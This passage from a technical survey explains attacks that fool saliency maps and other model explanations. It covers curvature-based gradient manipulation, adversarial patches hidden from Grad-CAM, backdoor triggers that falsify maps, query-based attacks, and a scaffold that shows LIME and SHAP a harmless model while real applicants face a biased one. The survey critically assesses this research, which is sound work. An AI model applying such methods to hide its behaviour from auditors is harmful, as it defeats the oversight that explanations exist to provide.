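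Gradient descent can't find this jump. At $(1, 0.99)$ the map is $(1,0)$, and it stays $(1,0)$ after any very small move, so the first term of the loss is flat there, even though a much better point lies 0.014 away.

Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus during the search:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

The softplus is a ReLU with a rounded corner, and a larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper. Its slope at $z$ is $\sigma(\beta z) = 1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Replacing $\max(a,b)$ with $b + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(a-b)$ changes the gradient to $(s, 1-s)$, where $s = \sigma(\beta(a-b))$.

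Suppose the attacker starts at $(1, 0.99)$ with $\beta = 100$ and wants the map $(0,1)$. The current map is $(0.73, 0.27)$, and its squared distance from the target is $2\sigma^2$, about 1.07. The derivative of this distance with respect to $a$ is $4\beta\sigma^2(1-\sigma)$, about 57, and the derivative with respect to $b$ is the negative of this. One descent step with a learning rate of 0.0002 moves the input to roughly $(0.9885, 1.0015)$. When the attacker puts the ReLU back, the gradient of $\max(a,b)$ at the new point is the target map $(0,1)$, and the output has risen from 1 to 1.0015. The penalty on output changes, omitted from this example, would correct that rise.

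Raising $\beta$ brings the softplus network closer to the real one but weakens the signal that guides the search. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, the derivative of 57 falls to about 0.2, because the softplus is already nearly as flat as the ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues raised $\beta$ gradually from 10 to 100 during the search, which worked slightly better than a fixed value. DenseNet-121 needed 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus network's maps didn't resemble the real ones. Raising $\beta$ didn't speed up the search for LRP, since LRP's rules don't explicitly use the second derivative of the ReLU.

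### Tests on pairs of photographs

The main experiment used a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and 100 images for each of six explanation methods. For every run, Dombrowski and colleagues drew two images at random from the test set and used the saliency map of one as the target for the other. The six methods were input gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and Pattern Attribution, which multiplies the network's weights by learned patterns before propagating the output back to the pixels.

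The predicted class stayed the same in every run, and the class probabilities moved by a median distance of about 0.001. Dombrowski and colleagues also held the scores before the softmax nearly constant in their tests on other networks, so the attack doesn't depend on adding the same amount to every score.

They compared the new maps with the targets by structural similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared error, and found a close match for all six methods. They set no threshold for success, so they have no success rate to compare with those of Heo and colleagues. But they published the results of every run, so readers can judge the matches themselves.

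This is good evidence of control over the map because the target was the map of a randomly chosen picture. In one example, the target map instead spelled out a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. Results for the gradient method were similar on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The evidence for small images is more limited, consisting of LRP maps for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

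Sarpong and Commey say that this study and the earlier one by Ghorbani and colleagues fooled Grad-CAM, but neither tested it. The evidence for class activation maps and Grad-CAM comes from other attacks.

### The curvature theorem

Let $s(x)$ be the network's output for the predicted class, and let $S$ be the surface of images with the same output as the original. An attacker who keeps the output fixed can move only along $S$. For example, if $s(a,b) = \max(a,b)$ and the original output is 1, $S$ consists of two straight edges that meet at a right angle at $(1,1)$. The gradient of $s$ is always perpendicular to $S$, so it changes direction only where $S$ bends.

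Dombrowski and colleagues made this precise for networks with softplus functions. They scaled the gradient to length 1:

$$h(x) = \frac{\nabla s(x)}{\|\nabla s(x)\|}$$

Their theorem states that for two nearby images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface $S$,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_S(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_S(p, p_0)$$

The quantities are as follows:

- $d_S(p,p_0)$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ that stays on $S$. In the example with $\max(a,b)$ the path has to go round the corner, so it is 0.02 long, although the straight line measures 0.014.
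- $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature in size. The principal curvatures measure how fast the unit gradient turns per unit of distance travelled along $S$, in each of its main directions. A flat surface has curvature 0, and a circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$.
- $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus.
- $C$ depends on the weights and on the smallest length that the gradient has in this neighbourhood. The theorem requires this length to stay above zero.

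The proof starts with the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of $s$ with respect to pairs of pixels. Each entry contains products of weights and one factor from the second derivative of a softplus, which is at most proportional to $\beta$, so the size of the Hessian is at most $\beta$ times a constant. The curvature of $S$ is the Hessian along the surface divided by the length of the gradient, so it has a similar limit. The unit gradient can turn by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ per unit of distance, and adding up these turns along the shortest path gives the result.

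The smoothed version of $\max(a,b)$ has the same output at $(1, 0.99)$ and $(0.99, 1)$ for every $\beta$, so the theorem applies to this pair. The largest curvature on the path is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. The table compares the actual change in the unit gradient with the first of the two limits.

| $\beta$ | Gradient at (1, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1) | Change in unit gradient | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
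| 1 | (0.502, 0.498) | (0.498, 0.502) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 1,000 | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | 1.41 | 13.4 |

With a low $\beta$, the limit on how much the map can change is tight, and the small change to the input hardly affects the map. At $\beta = 1{,}000$, the limit is useless because it exceeds 2, the most that two vectors of length 1 can differ.

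### What the bound leaves open

The theorem puts an upper bound on how much the gradient map can change along a surface of constant output. It shows that a gently curved softplus network has stable maps on each such surface, but not that a strongly curved network is easy to fool. The bound grows without limit as $\beta$ rises and the softplus approaches the ReLU, so it has no finite value for the ReLU networks that Dombrowski and colleagues attacked.

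The second limit, with $C$, is also very loose for deep networks. $C$ sums products of the layers' weight norms, where the norm of a layer is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For three layers with a norm of 10 each, $\beta = 1$ and a gradient of length at least 1, the constant is $10^4 + 10^5 + 10^6$, or 1.11 million. A path of length 0.001 then gives a limit of 1,110, although the largest possible change is 2. The formula does reliably show that a smaller $\beta$ or smaller weights reduce the worst case, which is the basis for smoothing the network as a defence.

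Strong curvature lets a small input change alter the gradient substantially, but doesn't ensure that the gradient can match any chosen map. For a smooth network and a small change $\delta$, the gradient changes by approximately $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian. The attacker therefore needs a small $\delta$ for which $H\delta$ is the target map minus the current one, which requires strong curvature in suitable directions. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such directions exist for an arbitrary target. The experiments with random pairs are the evidence that they usually do, at least closely enough for the maps to look alike.

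Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) later proved, in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, that the plain gradient changes by at most the largest Hessian norm times the length of any path between the two images. The path no longer has to keep the output fixed, so the result covers real attacks, in which the output changes slightly. They also derived a limit for ReLU networks that depends only on the weights.

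*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) defines normalised curvature as the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient, a ratio like the one in the first theorem, and uses it to limit the relative change in the gradient.

### A fixed limit on every pixel

Ghorbani and colleagues had a different goal, which was to make the map as wrong as possible within a fixed budget. If $D$ measures how far the new map has moved, the attacker solves

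$$\max_\delta\; D\big(h(x),\, h(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |\delta_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i$$

while the predicted class stays the same. The three versions of the attack described earlier differ only in $D$, which is minus the share of importance left on the original top $k$ pixels, the distance that the centre of mass has moved, or the share inside a chosen region.

Each step raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.5 intensity levels, depending on the sign of the derivative of $D$, and then clips the total change to $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$, a pixel that always moves the same way reaches the limit after 16 of the 300 steps. Ghorbani and colleagues used the softplus to obtain the derivative two years before Dombrowski and colleagues did, and they too tested the finished images on the ReLU network.

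The main test used SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, and three explanation methods: input gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's output with its output on a reference image. The top-k and centre-of-mass attacks lowered rank correlation about equally, but the centre-of-mass attack produced more visible changes. In the trailer truck example, a segmentation algorithm outlined the cloud used as the target region. This target is looser than a complete map because any pattern inside the outline meets it.

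Ghorbani and colleagues blame high dimension as well as curvature. They consider a score that depends on a single weighted sum, $s(x) = q(w^\top x)$, and shift every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The weighted sum then changes by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. If $w$ has length 1 and equal entries, this is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is $55\epsilon$ for a CIFAR-10 image and $388\epsilon$ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Their CIFAR-10 maps were harder to disturb than their ImageNet maps, which fits this argument, although the networks also differed.

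However, this simple model can't explain a fooled map. Its gradient always points along $w$, so changing the input scales every slope by the same factor, which normalisation removes. In the terms of the later theorem, its surfaces of constant output are flat. For the normalised map to change, the gradient must have at least two directions to switch between, as it does for $\max(a,b)$.

For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction that most changes the map with the direction that most changes the score, and described the two as orthogonal. This is consistent with an attacker being able to change the map without changing the score, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are usually within a degree or two of orthogonal.

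### A wrong class with a plausible map

The attacks described so far leave the prediction unchanged. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) changed the prediction and controlled the map at the same time. This falls outside the definition of saliency fooling used here, but it relies on the same technique. They controlled the map because an ordinary adversarial example often has a strange one, and a person who checks it might notice the attack.

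Their loss adds the cross-entropy for a wrong class $c_t$ to the distance between the map and a target $m_t$:

$$\min_{x'}\; -\log P_{c_t}(x') + \lambda\left\|h(x') - m_t\right\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon$$

They usually chose the original image's map as the target. The search worked better if it first ran about 400 steps of an ordinary adversarial attack and only then targeted the map. For gradient maps, they too had to work around the ReLU, so during backpropagation they replaced its slope with a function whose derivative is never zero.

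Zhang and colleagues tested four explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly. The first two were input gradients and class activation maps. The third, MASK, searches for a small region that lowers the class probability when replaced by noise. The fourth, RTS, trains a second network to produce the map directly. MASK was the hardest to attack because each of its maps comes from its own search. To attack it, they alternated between updating the mask and updating the image, looking one step ahead at how the mask would change.

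ResNet-50 assigned 98 to 100% of the altered images to the chosen wrong class, and DenseNet-169 assigned 96 to 100%, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. The altered images' maps were more than 60% closer to the original maps than the maps of ordinary adversarial examples were. On a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, the bright areas of the new and original maps had an overlap score above 0.62 (1 is a perfect match) for all four methods.

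Imposing a new map is harder than keeping an existing one, so it is a better test of control. For this test, Zhang and colleagues drew a rectangle or circle at a random place and angle and used it as the target mask. The table gives the results on ResNet-50, with distances measured as the average absolute difference per pixel.

| Explanation method | Reached the wrong class (%) | Distance from target mask | Distance from original map |
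|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Class activation map | 100 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | 99 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| RTS | 100 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The percentages count only changes of class, not whether the map matched the mask. The distances show strong control over class activation maps and RTS. The result is much less clear for input gradients, because the new map is only slightly closer to the mask than to the original. A blank map would also be close to a small mask.

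The attack rarely transferred between explanation methods. Images made to preserve the gradient map had class activation maps 0.24 away from those of the original images, compared with 0.22 for ordinary adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that each method captures only one aspect of the network. They note that an attacker could add several methods to the loss, but they did not test this.

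They also found a partial obstacle for Integrated Gradients. If the original image is the baseline, completeness makes the map's scores add up to the change in the output. Raising the probability of the wrong class by 0.9 then requires scores whose absolute values total at least 0.9. The argument is limited because users normally choose a fixed baseline, such as a black image. It also doesn't hinder attacks that keep the prediction, since the output then hardly changes.

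### A visible patch that Grad-CAM doesn't highlight

Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, pointed out a weakness in the experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues. An attacker who can alter the whole image might add new evidence for the same class, and a map that shifts to that evidence could be correct. Subramanya and colleagues therefore confined their attack to a small square. If the prediction changes, the square must be part of the cause, so a good saliency map should highlight it.

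The square measures 64 by 64 pixels in a corner of a 224 by 224 image, which is 8.2% of the area. Its pixels can take any values, so the patch is plainly visible. An ordinary adversarial patch minimises the cross-entropy for a wrong class. Subramanya and colleagues added the share of the Grad-CAM map that falls inside the patch:

$$\min_z\; -\log P_t(\tilde x) + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{patch}} \hat h_{ij}(\tilde x)$$

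Here $\tilde x$ is the image with patch $z$ pasted on, $t$ is the wrong class, and $\hat h$ is the Grad-CAM map for that class, scaled to sum to one. A map spread evenly over the image would have 8.2% of its total in the patch.

| Network | Ordinary patch: reached class $t$ (%) | Ordinary patch: share of map (%) | New patch: reached class $t$ (%) | New patch: share of map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
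| VGG19 | 99.98 | 76.3 | 77.9 | 6.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 61.9 | 90.3 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9 | 71.3 | 93.6 | 5.3 |
| GAIN | 94.3 | 37.9 | 94.7 | 3.2 |

The VGG19 figures come from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 figures come from 5,000. GAIN is a version of VGG19 whose training included object outlines to make its Grad-CAM maps more accurate, but this did not protect it from the attack.

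Hiding the patch made the attack less reliable on the three ordinary networks. On VGG19, the attack failed to produce the chosen class for more than a fifth of the images, and these failures could have lowered the patch's average share of the map. A second experiment, in which any wrong class counted as a success, largely rules this out. The hidden patch changed the prediction on nearly every image, and its share of the map was 2.6%, compared with 50.9% for an ordinary patch.

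An unusually dark corner might attract attention, so Subramanya and colleagues trained another patch that also brightened the map elsewhere. This patch contained 15% of the map's total value and made the network predict the chosen class in 83.5% of images.

Grad-CAM patches also affected occlusion maps, which are made by sliding a small black box over the image and recording how far the score falls. On GAIN, the patch's share of the occlusion map dropped from 80.4% to 31.6%. That was still almost four times its share of the image area, so a viewer would probably notice the patch.

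The same patch can work on many pictures. In a shorter version of the paper, Subramanya and colleagues report results for one reusable patch per class, trained on one set of photographs and tested on another. Averaged over 20 classes, these patches made the network predict the intended class in 93.6% of cases and contained 0.9% of the Grad-CAM map. Success varied by class, and the patch for "cow" worked on only 34.3% of images. Input attacks usually need a separate search for every image. A reusable patch avoids this, but anyone can see it.

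### Redirecting the heatmaps of CLIP

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) builds on the 2019 approach to attack CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP divides the image into patches, and a heatmap can show how similar each patch is to a given word. The paper's attack, X-Shift, changes a limited number of pixels to make some patches more similar to a chosen word, such as "ground", and includes a penalty for losing the original label, such as "bench".

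The attack changed the class probabilities by at most 0.004 across three versions of CLIP and three sets of images, but its effect on the heatmaps varied much more. Babadi and Karimipour measured the overlap between the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, where 1 means the same patches. The overlap was 0.45 to 0.55 on ImageNet and 0.73 to 0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. These scores measure how far the heatmap moved from the original, not how close it came to a chosen region, so they are weaker evidence of control than Dombrowski and colleagues' comparisons with a target map.

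## Does the attack work with a hidden trigger, without gradients, or on other kinds of model?

Location fooling makes every image's map highlight the same frame, so an auditor who looks at a dozen maps may notice. An attacker can avoid this with a backdoor, a behaviour trained into the network that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Images without the trigger keep their ordinary maps. The attacker has to control the training and get the trigger into the images whose maps they want to falsify.

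### A trigger that moves the map to the border

Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, started with trained networks, added triggered copies of some training images and used a different loss for each kind of image:

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{\beta L_C + \alpha L_S}{\alpha + \beta + 1}, \qquad L_{\text{triggered}} = \frac{\beta L_C + L_F}{\alpha + \beta + 1}$$

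$L_C$ is the cross-entropy with the correct label. $L_S$ is the mean squared error between the current map and the original network's map of the same image, and $L_F$ is the mask penalty, again with a frame as the target. For Grad-CAM on VGG19, Fang and Choromanska set $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so preserving the map of an ordinary image was weighted ten times as heavily as changing the map of a triggered one.

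Both triggers look harmless. The trigger was a popular photo filter called Nashville for photographs of 200 bird species, and a moiré pattern, the faint stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen, for chest X-rays.

They attacked three explanation methods: Grad-CAM, the input gradient of the loss, and VisualBackProp, which carries averaged feature maps from the last convolutional layer back to the pixels without using gradients. Full-resolution maps were hard to train on, so for the last two methods they averaged the maps over blocks of 16 or 32 pixels.

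The table shows the results for the frame target. The third column gives the share of triggered images whose maps passed the threshold for fooling, and the fourth gives the share of ordinary images whose maps did not. Performance is top-1 accuracy in per cent for birds. For X-rays it is the AUROC, the probability that the network ranks an image with a disease above one without it.

| Network | Explanation method | Triggered, fooled (%) | Ordinary, not fooled (%) | Performance, ordinary | Performance, triggered |
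|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | None (original) | – | – | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| | Grad-CAM | 99.5 | 99.4 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| | Input gradient | 79.1 | 94.6 | 73.3 | 71.2 |
| | VisualBackProp | 99.7 | 92.1 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| ResNet50, birds | None (original) | – | – | 81.7 | 78.6 |
| | Grad-CAM | 99.8 | 99.8 | 82.3 | 77.2 |
| | Input gradient | 43.5 | 90.7 | 77.7 | 75.9 |
| | VisualBackProp | 99.9 | 98.5 | 81.4 | 78.1 |
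| DenseNet121, X-rays | None (original) | – | – | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| | Grad-CAM | 83.7 | 99.9 | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| | Input gradient | 75.0 | 99.0 | 0.822 | 0.810 |
| | VisualBackProp | 94.0 | 100.0 | 0.836 | 0.825 |

The Grad-CAM attack lowered accuracy on ordinary bird photographs by at most 0.7 points. Fooling the input gradient lowered it by 4 points on ResNet50 and more than 7 on VGG19, drops that a buyer who knows the usual accuracy could notice.

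The fourth column applies the same threshold to images that should not pass it, a useful control that Heo and colleagues did not have. But it doesn't show that ordinary maps stayed the same, because a scrambled map would also count as "not fooled".

Fang and Choromanska chose the thresholds by eye, separately for each network and method, and some are lenient. For VisualBackProp on X-rays, the frame is one cell thick on a 14 by 14 map, so it covers 52 of the 196 cells. A map that is dark except for one bright cell has an error of about 0.27 and passes the 0.3 threshold. The 94.0% therefore shows that the trigger changed the maps, but not that they highlighted the frame. The Grad-CAM results for VGG19 and DenseNet121 are better evidence because they use the 2019 frame and the 2019 threshold of 0.2.

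One network can also fool all three methods at once if the penalty adds their errors together. On ResNet50, the joint attack fooled 99.8% of triggered Grad-CAM maps, 95.7% of gradient maps and 99.0% of VisualBackProp maps, with 80.1% accuracy on ordinary photographs. On VGG19, the rate for gradient maps was only 53.7%. A second explanation method is therefore a weak check if the attacker can guess which one the auditor will use, although attacks trained on a single method often transfer poorly to others.

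Swapping the two losses reverses the trigger's role, so the network produces false maps for ordinary images and real ones for images with the trigger. With Grad-CAM on ResNet50, 99.7% of the maps for ordinary images counted as fooled, and none of the maps for triggered images did. Viering and colleagues had already proposed using a trigger this way in their edited network, as Baniecki and Biecek note.

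The X-ray trigger is fragile. When Fang and Choromanska smoothed the images enough to disturb the moiré stripes, the attack's success rate for Grad-CAM fell from 83.7% to 17.5%, while the AUROC on ordinary images fell from 0.837 to 0.819. Smoothing did not stop the attack on the bird photographs, because the trigger there is a colour filter, which affects the whole picture and remains after smoothing.

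### Triggers that also change the prediction

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2023), in *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors*, combined the false map with an ordinary backdoor, which makes the network predict a class of the attacker's choice. They trained on the loss

$$L(x, y) = (1-\lambda)\,L_C(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two maps, either by mean squared error or by structural similarity. The target map $r_x$ depends on the image. For ordinary images, it is always the original network's map. For triggered images, the label and the target depend on the version of the attack:

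| Version | Label for triggered images | Target map for triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling | Correct class | A chosen pattern |
| Red herring | Attacker's class | A chosen or uninformative pattern |
| Full disguise | Attacker's class | The original map of the same image without the trigger |

Only the first version is saliency fooling as defined here, because the other two change the prediction. Full disguise needs a different target for every image, so the network can't just learn one picture.

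This version matters for defences that use saliency maps to find a trigger patch and then inspect or remove it. Noppel and colleagues report bypassing two such defences, SentiNet and Februus. For an Android malware classifier, they instead used a red herring, which makes the explanation highlight harmless features. Full disguise would not fool a malware analyst, because a program labelled harmless would still come with an explanation that points to its malicious features.

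During training, they replaced the ReLUs with softplus functions, as input attackers do. A model attack can work without this step, but a ReLU's slope gives training no signal about how to change which neurons are active, and softplus provides one.

The attacker needs control of the training process, as in Fang and Choromanska's attack. Noppel and colleagues set no threshold for successful fooling because they considered such thresholds subjective. Instead, they report how far each example is from its target. This avoids lenient cut-offs but leaves no success rate to compare with the table above.

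### Reaching a chosen map through queries

In *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Tamam, Lapid and Sipper showed that an attacker can steer an image's saliency map towards a chosen map without seeing the model's weights. Their attack, AttaXAI, needs only the class scores and the saliency map that the system returns for each submitted image.

It uses an evolution strategy, which tries many random changes and moves towards those that work best. In a basic version, the attacker adds noise $\sigma\varepsilon_i$ to the current image $n$ times, computes the loss $L$ for each copy from the returned scores and map, and estimates the gradient as

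$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The attacker then moves the image a small step against $\hat g$ and repeats the process.

This search doesn't need a softplus. In the earlier example of $\max(a,b)$, gradient descent gets stuck at $(1, 0.99)$. If the attacker instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to both inputs, about 36% of the noisy copies have $b > a$ and so have the target map $(0,1)$. Averaging over the copies gives the attacker a direction that the exact gradient doesn't provide.

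Tamam and colleagues tested whether an attacker can control the map, using four pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their altered images produced specific target maps while the outputs hardly changed. The main practical obstacle is the number of queries, because a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values and each noisy copy yields only one value of the loss. The attacker also needs a service that returns numerical scores and complete maps, not just a label.

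### A single step without a search

Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, avoided the long search but gave up the chosen map. Their attack works as follows:

1. Submit the image and find the runner-up class, the one with the second-highest probability. For a photograph of a dog, this might be "cat".
2. From a collection of cat pictures, take the one that the network most confidently labels "cat" and request its saliency map.
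3. Select a share $k$ of the values with positive importance in that map.
4. At those positions only, blend the cat picture into the dog picture: $\hat x = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha \bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the cat picture and $\alpha$ is between 0.03 and 0.15.

The attacker needs the system's predictions and explanations, plus images from the runner-up class. The attack has no target map, and the study measures only how much the explanation map changes. It divides the sum of the absolute differences between the original and new maps by the sum of the absolute values in the original, so a blank new map would score 100%.

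They attacked ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet images. The table compares the attack with Gaussian noise for DeepLIFT SHAP, a method that averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines. All values are percentages.

| $\alpha$ | $k$ | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
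| 0.03 | 5 | 27.2 | 29.1 | 54.2 | 23.2 |
| 0.06 | 20 | 66.9 | 58.1 | 129.3 | 68.7 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 30.9 | 35.7 | 78.7 | 47.2 |
| 0.15 | 80 | 110.6 | 96.4 | 188.8 | 122.0 |

On the transformer, the attack clearly changed the map more than noise did. On ResNet-18, its advantage was small, and noise did better when the attack changed few pixels. The noise also altered the images less, as measured by structural similarity, so the comparison favours the attack.

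The attack also changed the networks' predictions. Confidence in the original class changed by about 3 percentage points on both networks at $\alpha = 0.06$ and $k = 20\%$, compared with about 1 point for noise. At the strongest setting in the table, it changed by 17 points on ResNet-18 and 13 on the transformer. Pesce and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that an attack needing little compute can disturb the maps of one transformer, but not that it can control what they show.

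### What the CLIP attack controls

X-Shift, the attack on CLIP heatmaps, is also an attack on a transformer, but its target is a word and not a mask. If $s_i$ is the similarity of patch $i$ to the attacker's word, $P$ is the number of patches and $T$ contains the $K$ most similar ones, the main term of the loss is

$$L_{\text{map}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in T} s_i + \frac{\alpha}{P-K}\sum_{i \notin T} s_i$$

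Minimising this makes the most similar patches more similar and the others less similar. The attacker can choose a word, such as "ground", but can't use the formula to specify where on the map the bright patches should be.

Babadi and Karimipour call the attack grey-box and say it needs no access to the model's parameters, but every step uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. An attacker can easily get this gradient for CLIP, whose weights are public, but not for a private model that only answers queries.

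Another weakness in the evidence that X-Shift redirects explanations is that the paper defines its overlap score on the heatmap for the target word. If CLIP still predicts "bench", a user would normally ask for the "bench" heatmap, and the score doesn't directly measure how that heatmap changed.

The second problem is a test that removed parts of the loss. A lower overlap means a larger change:

| Loss used | Overlap before and after |
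|---|---|
| All terms | 0.786 |
| Only the map term | 0.818 |
| Only the terms for the prediction and for class margins in each patch | 0.724 |

The version without the map term changed the heatmap most, but Babadi and Karimipour describe the results as proof that the map term drives the change. The margin term may explain part of this result, since it also pushes patches towards the target word. If so, the test can't show that the map term is necessary.

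Images made for one version of CLIP had some effect on others. Changes computed on ViT-B/32 left an overlap of 0.59 on ViT-B/16 and 0.63 on ViT-L/14, while changes computed on ViT-L/14 left overlaps of 0.78 and 0.86 on the two smaller models. An attacker might therefore use a public model to attack a related private one, though the effect depends on which model they start from.

### A wrong diagnosis with the right explanation

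A time-series classifier labels a sequence of measurements, such as the electrical signal of a heartbeat. Its saliency map scores each moment and each sensor. Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, 2026) changed the prediction to a wrong class while keeping the map on a reference region. This is the time-series counterpart of Zhang and colleagues' attack on images, and neither attack meets the strict definition of saliency fooling.

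An ordinary adversarial attack changes almost every measurement slightly. Wang and colleagues proved that this can spoil the map. Suppose the series has $d$ values and the reference region $\Omega$ contains $|\Omega|$ of them. Under certain smoothness and sensitivity conditions, one such step of size $\varepsilon$ produces an expected total importance outside the region of at least

$$c\,\varepsilon\,(d - |\Omega|)$$

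where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $d$. Each outside value may receive very little importance, but in a long series the small amounts add up and the map becomes diffuse.

TSEF, an attack on time-series models, changes only a few connected segments of the series. It first searches for segments whose removal would bring both the prediction and the saliency map closer to the attacker's goals. It then splits these segments into frequencies with a Fourier transform, multiplies each frequency by a number between 0 and 2, and converts the result back into a time series. This changes trends and rhythms instead of adding scattered noise. The attack can't change any value by more than 10% of the series' range.

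The attacker needs complete access to the classifier and the explanation method, including the gradients of both. Wang and colleagues tested transformer classifiers with Integrated Gradients, TimeX and TimeX++. The last two methods train a separate network to mark the important moments.

The table gives results for TimeX++. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of series classified as the chosen wrong class. The second is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every point in the reference region ranks above every point outside it. PGD is a standard adversarial attack that doesn't take the map into account.

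| Data | PGD | Zhang and colleagues' attack, adapted | TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar (synthetic) | 84.6; 0.26 | 79.5; 0.62 | 84.8; 0.85 |
| SeqComb-MV (synthetic) | 74.5; 0.48 | 73.5; 0.63 | 78.9; 0.66 |
| Heart signals | 94.6; 0.64 | 93.5; 0.71 | 95.1; 0.71 |
| Physical activity | 59.7; 0.70 | 58.5; 0.82 | 61.4; 0.88 |
| Epilepsy | 19.1; 0.66 | 19.0; 0.84 | 19.9; 0.91 |

The clearest result is on LowVar. After random changes that almost never altered the prediction, the map scored 0.79 for matching the true region. It scored even higher after TSEF, although most predictions were then wrong. The heart signals are weaker evidence of control over the map, because PGD, which doesn't try to preserve the map, scored 0.64, the same as harmless noise. On the epilepsy data, four out of five attempts failed to produce the chosen class.

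Integrated Gradients was harder to hold in place. On LowVar, TSEF scored 0.55 with this method, compared with 0.19 for PGD.

In these tests, the reference region was either the known correct answer or the top 10% of the clean map. The results show that an attacker can change the diagnosis while preserving a plausible explanation, but not that the attacker could impose an arbitrary mask.

### Models that recognise the explainer's questions

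LIME and SHAP are black-box explanation methods. They alter the input, record how the output changes and compute importance scores from those changes. They need no gradients, so controlling the gradients alone is not enough to fool them.

LIME creates altered copies $z$ of an input $x$ and fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to copies close to $x$:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w^\top z - b\big)^2$$

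Here $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight of a copy, and the fitted coefficients $w$ are the explanation. SHAP replaces some features with values from a reference case and measures the effect of restoring each one. A feature's score is its average effect over all possible orders of restoring the features.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited the fact that many altered inputs look unrealistic. They wrapped a biased model $f$ and a harmless model $\psi$ in one system:

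$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Slack and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish real records from altered copies like those LIME or SHAP would generate. Real people get the biased decision, while most of the explainer's queries go to the harmless model. The attack exploits the model's freedom off the data manifold by changing its outputs there, not only their slopes.

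In the loan example with a fixed tax rate, suppose $f$ approves men and rejects women, while $\psi$ approves anyone with an income of at least 0.6. The system can recognise an altered applicant by checking whether taxes are 40% of income. LIME changes income and taxes independently, which breaks the rule almost every time. Its linear model therefore describes $\psi$, and gender appears irrelevant.

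SHAP is harder to fool here because some of its altered applicants are realistic. For example, a woman has an income of 0.5 and pays 0.2 in taxes, while the reference man has an income of 0.8 and pays 0.32. In the last column, 1 means approval.

| Taken from the woman | Resulting applicant | Obeys tax rule? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Man, 0.8, 0.32 | Yes | 1 |
| Gender | Woman, 0.8, 0.32 | Yes | 0 |
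| Income | Man, 0.5, 0.32 | No | 0 |
| Taxes | Man, 0.8, 0.2 | No | 1 |
| Gender and income | Woman, 0.5, 0.32 | No | 0 |
| Gender and taxes | Woman, 0.8, 0.2 | No | 1 |
| Income and taxes | Man, 0.5, 0.2 | Yes | 1 |
| Everything | Woman, 0.5, 0.2 | Yes | 0 |

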